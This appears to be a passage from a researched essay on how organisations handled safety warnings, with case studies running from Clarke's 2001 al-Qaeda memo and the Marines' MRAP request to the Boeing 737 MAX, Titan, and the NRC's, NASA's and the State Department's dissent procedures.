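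On 9 May 2001 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, told Congress that protecting citizens from terrorist attacks was among the nation's most fundamental responsibilities, but the Justice Department's budget guidance the next day named gun crime, drug trafficking and civil rights as priorities and left out counterterrorism. Dale Watson, who ran counterterrorism at the FBI, told the 9/11 Commission that he almost fell out of his chair when he saw it. On 10 September Ashcroft rejected the acting FBI director's appeal for more counterterrorism money. The administration was not wholly indifferent, though, since its first budget proposed a 27 per cent increase in CIA counterterrorism funding.

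Rice accepted the warning that al-Qaeda was dangerous. She argued that a policy on al-Qaeda needed a policy on Afghanistan, which in turn needed one on Pakistan, and that the papers she received in January had no workable approach to either country. That was a serious reason to settle the regional policies first. Clarke objected that small steps, such as enough aid to keep the Northern Alliance fighting, did not have to wait for those policies. He had lost similar arguments under Clinton, including one for aiding the Northern Alliance.

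Adopting Clarke's proposals might have made little difference to the attacks. Slade Gorton, a Republican member of the 9/11 Commission, asked him whether there was the remotest chance that adopting all of them the day after his memo would have prevented 9/11, and Clarke said no. The proposals mostly concerned Afghanistan, but two of the hijackers had first entered the United States a year before the memo, and others had since begun pilot training there. The Commission wrote that it could not know whether any step would have defeated the plot, but that nothing the government did from 1998 to 2001 had even delayed it. An earlier meeting of the principals might have pushed the FBI and the aviation authorities to look harder for threats inside the United States, but that is speculation.

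Hindsight also makes the memo look more specific than it was. On 4 September Clarke sent Rice an angry personal note asking her to imagine the day after an attack, with hundreds of Americans dead. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* points out that he did not write "thousands". Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackers would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports. He was right about the size of the danger but knew no more than anyone else about where an attack would happen.

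In May or June 2001 Clarke asked to move to cybersecurity because he did not think the administration was serious about al-Qaeda. Rice said he never expressed this frustration to her. He made his criticism public in 2004, after leaving the government, and Rice wrote in the Washington Post that nobody had turned over an al-Qaeda plan to the new administration. Readers could not check this, because the memo was still secret. Officials declassified it the day before Rice testified, but the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes government records, did not obtain and post it until February 2005. In the meantime Mitch McConnell told the Senate that Clarke lacked credibility and had a grudge, and Tom Daschle accused the White House of declassifying documents selectively to discredit him. The text confirmed that Clarke had asked for the meeting and attached a strategy, though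 not that the strategy was complete. (Philip Zelikow, the Commission's executive director, had advised Rice during the transition, a connection that the Commission's report mentions.)

### The Marines' request for mine-resistant vehicles, 2005

The Marine Corps let an urgent request lapse without anyone refusing it, whereas Rice and Hadley had at least decided the order in which things would happen. On 17 February 2005 a general with the Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs. Humvees are light, low and flat-bottomed, which made them particularly vulnerable to bombs buried in roads. An MRAP has a V-shaped armoured hull that protects the people inside. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured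 in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee.

The inspector general's auditors found that the request went to the Corps's Combat Development Command, where a working group had to recommend a course of action to a council of senior officers. One version of the group's information paper recommended buying a limited number of MRAPs immediately. On 29 March mid-level officers proposed MRAPs to a safety board. The assistant commandant, who chaired the board, liked the idea and ordered a study of whether to replace the Humvee, but the command could not show the auditors that anyone had done the study.

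In June the commandant, the Corps' most senior officer, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armoured model, the M1114. The Corps needed 1,809 of them, at about $415 million in total or roughly $230,000 each, and the M1114 was already in production. An MRAP could cost as much as $1 million, according to an Associated Press story in the Honolulu Advertiser. The general in charge of Marine forces in the Pacific replied to everyone on the email announcing the decision and said the troops needed more than M1114s. He told the auditors he did not know what happened to his recommendation.

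On 8 August the working group told the council that the MRAP request had no processing problems and that the Corps' purchasing command was developing a solution. But the purchasing command was waiting for the council to approve the request, and the council could not approve it without a recommendation from the working group, so work stopped. On 7 November 2006 an information technology specialist closed the file.

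The former commandant said he had never meant his Humvee decision to stop the MRAP request. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that it apparently had stopped the request, because the staff treated the M1114 as the available answer to roadside bombs. The M1114 did not adequately protect people from bombs under the vehicle, which insurgents turned to increasingly in the summer of 2006. Commanders in Iraq asked for 1,185 MRAPs that year through a different channel, which led to a purchasing programme. In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the programme the Pentagon's top priority, and by November 2008 it had shipped more than 12,000 vehicles.

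The public learned of the 2005 request largely through Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser at Marine Corps headquarters who had worked in Iraq. His *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Case Study* traces the vehicles' history from 1996, when a Marine captain introduced the Corps to the idea. According to the Associated Press, Gayl accused the Corps of "gross mismanagement" and wrote that hundreds of Marines had been killed or injured as a result. In his account, officials saw the heavy vehicles as a threat to funding for lighter ones still years from the field.

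The assistant commandant asked for the audit because of Gayl's study. The auditors found no criminal negligence, but they confirmed that the command had not followed its own process. Their audit is better evidence of what the staff did than of why they did it. The working group discussed cost, reliability and whether a heavy vehicle suited a force meant to deploy quickly, which fits both Gayl's explanation and an honest preference for something the Corps could get sooner. An article in Small Wars Journal that attacked the Pentagon's arguments against MRAPs relied on Gayl's study and the audit, so it hardly counts as a third source.

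The general who signed the request, by then commanding another Marine expeditionary force, later defended the decision against it. He told the auditors that the M1114 had met the threat in 2005 and that he had expected MRAPs within two to five years. They pointed out that he had marked the request as urgent and given it the highest priority. The Government Accountability Project, which helped Gayl take his findings to Congress and journalists, wrote that he went outside the Corps only after seeing how it responded to his internal warnings. POGO's *Internal Study* reported that his superiors had retaliated twice and that the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects whistleblowers, was investigating. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a member asked officials whether the Corps had ordered him to stop work on the study. In 2010 the Corps suspended his security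 clearance over an alleged breach of computer rules. He eventually returned to work, and the two sides settled in 2014.

All this assumes that the vehicles were worth buying, which the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan disputed in Foreign Affairs in 2012. They compared casualties in US Army units before and after they received better-protected vehicles. For infantry, replacing unarmoured Humvees with armoured ones saved lives at a cost the economists judged acceptable, using a threshold of $7.5 million per life. Replacing armoured Humvees with MRAPs, at about $600,000 each, did not noticeably reduce deaths. If they are right, the commandant made the better purchase in 2005, though for the wrong reasons, since his staff never properly compared the two vehicles.

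Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder, researchers at the National Defense University, defended MRAPs in the same magazine. The defenders' best evidence is the outcome of individual bomb attacks, where the inspector general's figure strongly favours the MRAP. Both findings could be accurate, because infantry also die on foot, insurgents can build bigger bombs or choose other targets, and a commander with safer vehicles may send them down worse roads. A unit's total deaths reflect all of these effects, but the measure is noisy and could miss a real benefit. The Army's later experience is only a partial guide to what 1,169 vehicles would have done for Marines in 2005 and 2006, particularly if the Corps had sent them to the most dangerous roads, as the Pacific commander wanted.

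### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, eight months after Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its competing jet. Boeing promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly the MAX, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did. The MAX had larger engines, which could tip the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

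The fullest account is the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. They obtained emails in which Boeing employees had raised weaknesses in MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, years earlier. In 2015, for example, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. Its engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and rated the result catastrophic.

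Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained internally in 2019 that managers had rejected another proposal for the MAX, synthetic airspeed, because of its cost and because it might require more pilot training. The system, already on Boeing's 787, estimates a plane's speed from other data and so helps to catch a bad sensor. His complaint is good evidence of how Boeing ranked its aims, but it is weaker as a warning because he filed it after the second crash and acknowledged that nobody could say for certain whether the system would have prevented either one.

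Ed Pierson warned before anyone died, though about a different danger. He was a senior manager at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, which was raising 737 production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month in 2018. Parts were arriving late, and employees were working long overtime and doing jobs out of sequence. On 9 June he emailed the head of the 737 programme, Scott Campbell, to recommend shutting down the line until the factory caught up. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. When they met in July, Pierson said the military would have stopped for lesser problems. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

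Pierson retired that August. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December and to its board in February 2019, asking for action on the factory. The Ethiopian Airlines crash came less than three weeks after his letter to the board. He then approached federal agencies and testified to Congress. Boeing could do little to him by then, so his case is a poor test of how it treated critics. His lawyers at Constantine Cannon say the committee confirmed his concerns about production quality and weak oversight.

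Boeing rejected any link between Pierson's concerns about the factory and the crashes. The Lion Air investigators traced the bad reading to a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from production, but their American and French counterparts thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. Pierson was right that the factory was strained and may have been partly right about the second crash, but shutting the line for a few weeks would not have changed how MCAS worked.

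Pressure on staff is easier to establish. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees, who act on its behalf while the manufacturer pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had these figures about two years before the first MAX crash. The figures cover its certification staff generally and do not show that pressure altered any particular decision on the MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee (2020), the FAA notified Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 of two investigations of the delegation programme, and Bloomberg reported that these concerned undue pressure.

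Committee staff also blamed the regulator. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* summarises their finding that FAA management sided with Boeing after the agency's own inspectors had recommended otherwise. An employee who took a warning to the FAA might have met the same priorities there. The committee's own summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), lists faulty assumptions by Boeing engineers alongside management's lack of openness, so some of the people who should have raised the alarm thought the design was fine.

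### Andrew Harris and Microsoft's login flaw

In 2016 Andrew Harris, who investigated attacks on Microsoft's customers, was studying a break-in at a large technology company when he found a weakness in how many organisations log in to online services. An employee signs in once to the organisation's own server, which runs a Microsoft product, and the server issues a signed digital pass that other programs accept. An intruder who steals the signing key can forge a pass for anybody and needs no password or code sent to a phone. The forged pass looks genuine, so the theft is hard to detect.

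ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published Harris's account in June 2024. He proposed that customers temporarily turn off the single sign-in while Microsoft worked on a permanent fix. Microsoft's security response centre replied that an attacker would first need control of the customer's server, so the flaw did not cross a boundary that Microsoft undertook to defend. Harris then went to the managers responsible for the product. They objected that a public warning would alert hackers and that losing the convenient sign-in would drive customers to a competitor. According to Harris, one manager also worried about Microsoft's chances of winning federal contracts when the government was preparing to spend heavily on cloud computing.

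The response centre disputed how serious the danger was, and an outside expert could have tested its reasoning. The product managers put sales first. An organisation can combine these two positions without anybody lying, because a technical judgement that the flaw is minor makes the commercial argument seem reasonable. Microsoft told ProPublica that its assessment had gone through several reviews and matched the industry consensus. The security company CyberArk published the attack technique in 2017 and named it Golden SAML, so other companies had also had time to react.

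Harris told some sensitive customers about the problem himself and oversaw the fix at the New York Police Department. This external disclosure reached only the customers he could contact. He left in frustration in August 2020 and joined a competing security firm. Four months later, US officials revealed the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers had inserted malicious code into updates for widely used network software. The hackers used the flaw Harris had identified to take data from federal agencies. One was the agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile, as the reporter Renee Dudley discussed on New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

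Harris's fix would have made it harder for the hackers to move from an agency's own network to its email and files in the cloud. It would not have kept them out of the network, because they got in through the SolarWinds software. Some agencies might have left single sign-in on even after a clear warning, but they never had the choice.

The evidence for the commercial motive is thinner than the amount of coverage suggests. CRN's *Microsoft Dismissed Warning About Flaw Later Exploited During SolarWinds Attacks* attributes its account to ProPublica, and the Online Journalism Awards site is describing the same investigation when it says Microsoft refused to act for fear of losing contracts. Harris and Microsoft both have an interest in how people see these events, and no official inquiry has compelled the managers to testify about what they told him. On the day the story came out, Microsoft's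 president accepted responsibility before Congress for failings identified in a critical government report, but that report concerned a different attack, by Chinese hackers in 2023.

### David Lochridge and the Titan submersible

OceanGate, a Washington State company, built a submersible called Titan to carry paying passengers to the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, chose a carbon-fibre hull, although submersible makers had avoided the material for such depths because repeated pressure can cause damage that is hard to see. He also declined independent certification, saying it would slow innovation.

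David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected Titan in January 2018 and wrote a report on its defects. He wanted the hull scanned for hidden flaws, which OceanGate had not done. He also learned that the maker of the viewport would certify it only to 1,300 metres, about a third of the planned depth. He sent the report to Rush and other executives. They met him the next day, and OceanGate then dismissed him. The company said that Lochridge was not an engineer and had refused to accept its lead engineer's assurances.

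Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles workers' retaliation claims. OceanGate sued him and his wife for disclosing confidential information, and he countersued. The agency had a backlog and the legal bills were mounting, so he settled late in 2018 and dropped the complaint. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded on its way to the wreck, killing Rush and four other people.

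The US Coast Guard held two weeks of public hearings in 2024 and released its report in August 2025. HSToday's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation Releases Report on Titan Submersible Disaster* quoted the chair of the investigation calling the deaths preventable. Deliso (2025) reported in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* that the investigators singled out Rush, who had ignored repeated warnings. They also found that OceanGate had intimidated employees who raised concerns. This included a "SLAPP lawsuit against a whistleblower" (DredgeWire, *OceanGate Submersible Implosion Findings*, 2025), a suit meant to silence a critic through the cost of defending it. An OceanGate spokesperson told NPR that the company had wound down its operations and cooperated with the investigation (WBHM, *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable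 and faults company’s CEO*).

The Coast Guard also faulted OSHA for failing to follow up properly on the 2018 complaint, and asked for better communication between the two agencies. According to The Maritime Executive, the Coast Guard thought proper follow-up might have brought OceanGate into compliance or led it to abandon the Titanic trips. The uncertainty is reasonable because OceanGate found a crack in the original hull in 2019 and replaced it, so Lochridge had never inspected the hull that imploded. His broader warning still applied, because the new hull was also carbon fibre and no independent body had certified it either. OceanGate had another warning in 2022, when its sensors recorded a change in the hull after a loud bang on a dive, but the company did not properly investigate the change.

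### What the five cases share and where they differ

| Warning | What came first | Who ranked them | Main written evidence | What happened to the person who warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke on al-Qaeda, 2001 | A regional policy review and meetings on other subjects | Rice and Hadley | The January memo and the Commission's account of the meetings | He changed posts at his own request; senators attacked his credibility in 2004 |
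| Marines' request for MRAPs, 2005 | Armoured Humvees and, according to Gayl, future light vehicles | Combat Development Command staff, following the commandant's decision | The request and the inspector general's audit | The general kept rising; Gayl alleged retaliation and settled |
| Pierson and others on the 737 MAX, 2015 to 2019 | Competition with Airbus, low training costs and production targets | Boeing's programme managers | Internal emails, Pierson's letters and the 2016 survey | Pierson had already retired when the first plane crashed |
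| Harris on Microsoft's login flaw, 2016 to 2020 | Sales, including federal contracts | Product managers, according to Harris | ProPublica's reporting | He resigned and joined a competitor |
| Lochridge on Titan, 2018 | Rush's timetable for Titanic dives | Rush | Lochridge's report and the Coast Guard's findings | OceanGate dismissed and sued him |

In all five cases the warning reached someone with the power to act on it, usually in writing. Leaders also had more definite reasons to attend to the favoured aim than to the danger. Boeing had a monthly production target, the Marines had a vehicle they could order at once, and Microsoft had contracts to win, while nobody could say when a terrorist attack or a hull failure would happen.

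Outright refusals were rare. Rush and Campbell turned their critics down in person, but Clarke's request went to a different committee and the Marines got no decision. A person whose warning is refused can escalate the refusal. The officers who wanted MRAPs had only a request that still appeared to be open, and more than a year passed before commanders in Iraq tried another route.

The cases differ most in how much good heeding the warning would have done. Certifying Titan, or cancelling the dives, would almost certainly have saved five people. Giving MCAS a second sensor to check against would probably have prevented both 737 crashes, but stopping Pierson's production line would not. Harris's fix would have limited a theft. People who have studied the casualty figures still dispute the benefit of the MRAPs. Clarke's warning preceded by far the largest loss of life, and he was the only one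 of the five to testify that acting on his warning would not have prevented the disaster.

Sharing the danger did not reliably make leaders heed warnings either. Rice worked in the White House, which Clarke had named as a possible target, and Rush piloted Titan himself. Rush seems to have believed his hull was safe, and if so, sharing the risk only made him more confident in front of his passengers.

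Lochridge and Gayl fared worst at work, and both had written formal reports on failings inside their own organisations. The Marine general signed an equally blunt warning, but he was asking for equipment and blamed nobody. Two people are too few to establish a pattern, and the surveys of retaliation are a better place to look for one.

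## Formal dissent procedures and how their warnings fared

Nearly every warning in the inquiries so far came before a disaster, which is why somebody investigated it. Nobody sets up a commission over a warning that managers overruled and that then came to nothing. Some invented numbers show how much this distorts the picture. Suppose staff raise 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are right, meaning that an accident will follow unless somebody acts. Managers act on 100 and overrule the rest:

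| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers act | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Managers overrule | 10 | 890 | 900 |

The ten correct warnings that managers overruled lead to accidents, and inquiries later examine those ten, so every case investigators see is one in which a manager wrongly overruled an engineer. Yet only about 1 per cent of the overruled warnings were correct. The managers had some skill, since the warnings they acted on were nine times as likely to be correct as those they overruled.

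This does not clear the managers. In the earlier example, a delay cost $2 million, an accident cost $500 million and a fix halved the risk. At those prices, acting on all 900 warnings would cost $1.8 billion and prevent about five accidents worth $2.5 billion, so the managers should have acted on every warning, including the false alarms. If only two of the 900 had been right, overruling them all would have been cheaper. An inquiry would look much the same in either case, with a memo that predicted the accident and a manager who ignored it. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need to count the warnings that no accident followed.

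Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a warning. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told some readers beforehand which outcome had supposedly occurred, and they rated it as more likely than the readers he had not told. In further experiments he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they could not set it aside. This tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it is called hindsight bias, and anyone who reads Boisjoly's memo today is subject to it. After a safe landing, the same bias makes the person who objected look more foolish than the evidence warranted.

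An agency with a formal dissent procedure files each dissent whether or not an accident follows, so its records include some warnings that inquiries miss.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a differing opinion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has the best-documented procedure. It was already running by 1987, when the first of several panels reviewed it, and the Department of Energy later modelled its own on it. Staff who object to a draft can use a process called non-concurrence, which dates from 2006. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a Differing Professional Opinion, or DPO. The directive that the NRC (2023) issued sets out the steps:

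1. The employee normally raises the disagreement informally first, with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the position.
2. The employee fills in a form describing the agency's position, the objection, an alternative, and what could happen if the agency does not change its mind. The employee also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and may nominate panel members.
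3. A programme manager has ten business days to check that the submission qualifies, and may bring the two sides together for a quick settlement.
4. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the dissent. One member normally comes from the employee's list. The chair is a senior official who cannot be the employee's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. The panel must ignore the employee's qualifications and motives, and has 75 business days to report.
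5. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, within 30 business days, and explains it in writing. The panel's conclusions do not bind this official.
6. The employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations. Contractors cannot appeal, and the appeal decision is final.
7. The employee says whether the file should be public. Management then decides, and the official who ruled on the dissent has the last word on what to release.

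The fifth step is the weak point, because the person who decides usually runs the office whose position is in dispute. The panel's independent members can only advise. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since the office head, unlike a temporary panel, will be accountable for the decision. For a similar reason, NASA makes a single person responsible for accepting a risk. But the appeal is the employee's only protection against a biased office head. In the meantime, the employee must carry out any work that follows from the decision, though the directive lets staff take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress at any point.

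An employee who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned form to a manager who agrees to act as a surrogate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar surrogate for a hypothetical US government project to build advanced AI, and would require the project's dissent channel to resolve concerns as well as record them.

The 2023 goals allow 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, almost ten months in total, which is too slow for some disputes. At the Palo Verde plant, for instance, one of a reactor's emergency diesel generators was heavily damaged. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days without it, and the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. The NRC approved both requests, and one or more of its staff filed DPOs against the approvals, according to *NRC's Decision Making: 18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong*,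 by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety. If a DPO took the full 135 days, the decision would come months after the reactor had finished running on one generator.

### How often the NRC's dissenters prevailed

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely use the differing professional opinion procedure. The agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, but the NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions in the decade from 2004, of which it had decided 24.

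The agency has published no simple success rate, but a 2002 review gives a rough idea of one. A panel of NRC managers and a union representative read the files of all 47 dissents since 1994, most of which had gone through an informal first stage that the agency has since dropped. They judged that 13 had made a significant contribution and that six of those 13 dissenters had already received enough recognition. They recommended awards for two of the others, whose filings had changed and improved regulatory decisions. So at least 4 per cent of the dissents changed a decision and about 28 per cent were useful, both well above the 1 per cent in the invented example. But people seldom file a dissent over a passing doubt, and a useful contribution is easier to make than a correct prediction of an accident.

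No American power reactor had a serious accident in those years, so an inquiry that started from accidents would have missed all 47 cases.

Successful dissents would also be hard to define and count, because a dissent can be right on one point and wrong on another, and the office head can still reject the panel's view of both. In the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), a panel considered one by one an employee's objections to how the agency had followed up an illegal shipment from a nuclear plant in Washington State. It upheld at least one because it "could not understand the rationale" for what inspectors had accepted.

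Michael Peck, an NRC inspector, found that the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California had not fully evaluated whether an earthquake on the nearby Shoreline Fault could damage vital equipment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon*, he concluded that neither the company nor the NRC had an adequate legal basis for running the plant, and he filed both a non-concurrence and a DPO. The agency rejected the DPO in 2014 and also rejected his appeal. Peck argued that nobody had shown the plant would withstand such an earthquake, not that it would fail. Thiokol's engineers lost the same argument over the burden of proof in 1986. Because damaging earthquakes are rare, years without one do little to show who was right.

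John Harrison led a review of the dissent procedures for the NRC. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that the senior managers and others he interviewed broadly agreed that the agency would want a formal way to express and answer dissent even if no dissent ever changed a decision. That is a defensible view of what staff are owed, but it also means that managers could be satisfied with a procedure that never prevented anything.

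### What happened to the people who filed

Accounts of retaliation at the NRC conflict, partly because so few people have filed. In 2014 the agency surveyed the 12 DPO submitters who still worked there. Nine replied, and all nine said management had heard their views. Eight thought the NRC had treated them fairly, seven thought the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. But the survey excluded submitters who had left. If dissenters whose careers suffered were more likely to leave, the survey would have missed the worst cases.

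Three-quarters of the people who had used non-concurrence and answered a 2013 survey said that they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The NRC's inspector general had looked into such complaints in 2010. In several cases the filer's rating had dropped in the next review period, but the auditors could not establish that the filing was the cause. Employees who file may also disagree with their managers about much else, so a lower rating could have other causes.

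The agency then studied the problem itself. In the public copy, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the counts of affected submitters are blacked out because they were so small that they might have identified people. Many had told the agency that they suffered for filing, for example by losing work or a chance of promotion. Yet only about five formal reports of reprisal seem to have reached the agency in three years. The study suggested that victims might expect disbelief or further punishment if they complained, but acknowledged that the evidence for this was only anecdotal. It concluded that the data did not show reprisal to be pervasive.

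The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* draws the opposite conclusion from the same material. Its best evidence is a 2015 staff survey in which 20 per cent of employees had heard, within the past year, of someone meeting a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Because the figure includes people who had only heard about a case, a single notorious one could account for many of those answers. But rumour can still keep people quiet. About 15 per cent of staff said they would not use the formal procedures, and 82 per cent of that group gave fear of the consequences as the reason. Other answers had improved. The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015.

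### Faster answers from 2026

Harrison sorted more than 400 complaints about the procedures and found that dissenters mostly doubted the process worked, while the managers who had to decide the cases mostly minded how much time it took. Both sides had complained about delay since at least 2000, when the agency's inspector general noted in *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* that some cases had gone unanswered for years.

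In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion (DPO) from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, and for a non-concurrence to between 11 and 15. Staff now rank each dissent by safety significance and put more effort into the higher-ranked ones, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, had told the agency to keep the effect of dissents on its schedules proportionate to their safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, had also recommended this. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant" and that thoroughness would not suffer. He also said that staff use the two procedures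 about ten times a year or less, so the delays can have affected only a tiny share of the agency's work.

A quick answer can be better for the dissenter too. Under the new target, an objection to Palo Verde's 62 days could have had an answer while the reactor was still running on one generator. But dissenters often claim that the agency has underrated a danger, and the person ranking the dissent may share the agency's view and so give it a light review. Peck's earthquake question would also have been hard to study properly in four weeks, when panels used to have 15 weeks for the report alone. The NRC tried the faster process twice before adopting it and took an average of 7.5 business days, but both trials were non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence of how it will work for a DPO.

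### NASA's dissents and the Orion heat shield

Outsiders have far less data on NASA's formal dissent process. Harrison, comparing the NRC with other organisations, noted that NASA accepted anonymous dissents and had an ombudsman to help settle disputes. But NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration had no performance measures for their dissent processes except questions in staff surveys. Without knowing how many dissents were filed, how many succeeded and how long they took, nobody outside NASA can check whether its process works.

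A public argument over NASA's Orion capsule is more informative, because people outside the agency could follow it from the warning to the result. Orion carries astronauts around the Moon. Its heat shield is made of Avcoat, a material that should char and wear away gradually as the capsule returns through the atmosphere. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, the charred layer came off in pieces in more than 100 places, according to Smithsonian magazine's *NASA’s Orion Capsule Heat Shield Wore Away in More Than 100 Places*. NASA's inspector general thought this posed significant risks to a crew, and that the debris could also damage the parachutes. In May 2024, the inspector general's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* reported that engineers were considering two remedies, a modified shield or a different path through the atmosphere.

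NASA took about 200 samples from the damaged shield and compared them with readings from sensors inside it. Engineers concluded that gas had built up in the Avcoat and cracked it. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* explains that the parts of the shield that let gas through more easily had not lost char in the same way. The engineers attributed much of the damage to the flight path, called a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere and rises again before its final descent. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield it had already built for Artemis II and change the flight path.

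The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields at NASA. He argued that the agency still could not predict how cracks would start and spread in the material, so its confidence in the new path was unfounded. He also thought NASA was reasoning as it had before Challenger and Columbia. On this view, the agency should have fitted a better shield or flown again without a crew. Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator, invited Camarda to a meeting with the engineers in January 2026. Camarda left unconvinced, and Isaacman went ahead.

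NASA mostly treated this warning as wrong and gave technical reasons that Camarda could dispute. It also had a schedule reason to reject the warning, since replacing a finished shield would have delayed the flight, so nobody can be sure how the engineers would have judged the evidence with more time. Still, the warning reached the official with the final say, unlike Thiokol's objection in 1986.

Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026 with four astronauts aboard. Its commander, Reid Wiseman, saw a little char loss on the shoulder, where the heat shield meets the cone of the capsule (*Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*). NASA (2026) called the loss minimal after its first inspection, and Live Science reported that the tiles had not cracked (*Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*). Isaacman answered doubters online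 by predicting that photographs would show a stark difference from Artemis I (WRTV, *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online*). These were early checks of the surface. NASA planned to cut samples from the shield and X-ray it over the summer (FOX 35 Orlando, *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform?*), which could find cracks that a camera cannot see.

The crew's survival on a single flight is weak evidence. The state of the shield is better evidence, and it supports NASA, whose explanation implied that there would be little char loss on the new path. Camarda had doubted that the agency could know this. The flight does not show that he was unreasonable to ask for more proof beforehand. If the capsule had burned up, an inquiry would probably have treated his objections as the Challenger inquiry treated Boisjoly's memo.

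### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The U.S. State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to foreign policy without going public. In *Dissent Channel* (1998), the department promised them "serious, high-level review and response". The secretary of state's Policy Planning Staff handles the messages, with a target of 30 to 60 working days for a substantive reply. No independent panel reviews the messages, so dissenters can count on little more than an answer from the people who run the policy.

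Diplomats used the US State Department's Dissent Channel 123 times in its first four decades, and have recently sent about four or five messages a year. The messages are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many succeeded. Most of the famous ones failed. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, sent a telegram condemning US support for Pakistan's military ruler during the mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and recalled him.

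The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes the State Department's Dissent Channel as a way to reach senior leaders without fear of retaliation or exposure. Both protections have failed at times. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017) discusses two leaked messages, one on the Obama administration's Syria policy and one against Donald Trump's first ban on travellers from seven Muslim-majority countries. After the second, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, suggested that officials who objected should accept the policy or leave, which The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel* called a thinly veiled threat. A leak turns a message into external disclosure, perhaps against the wishes of most of its signatories.

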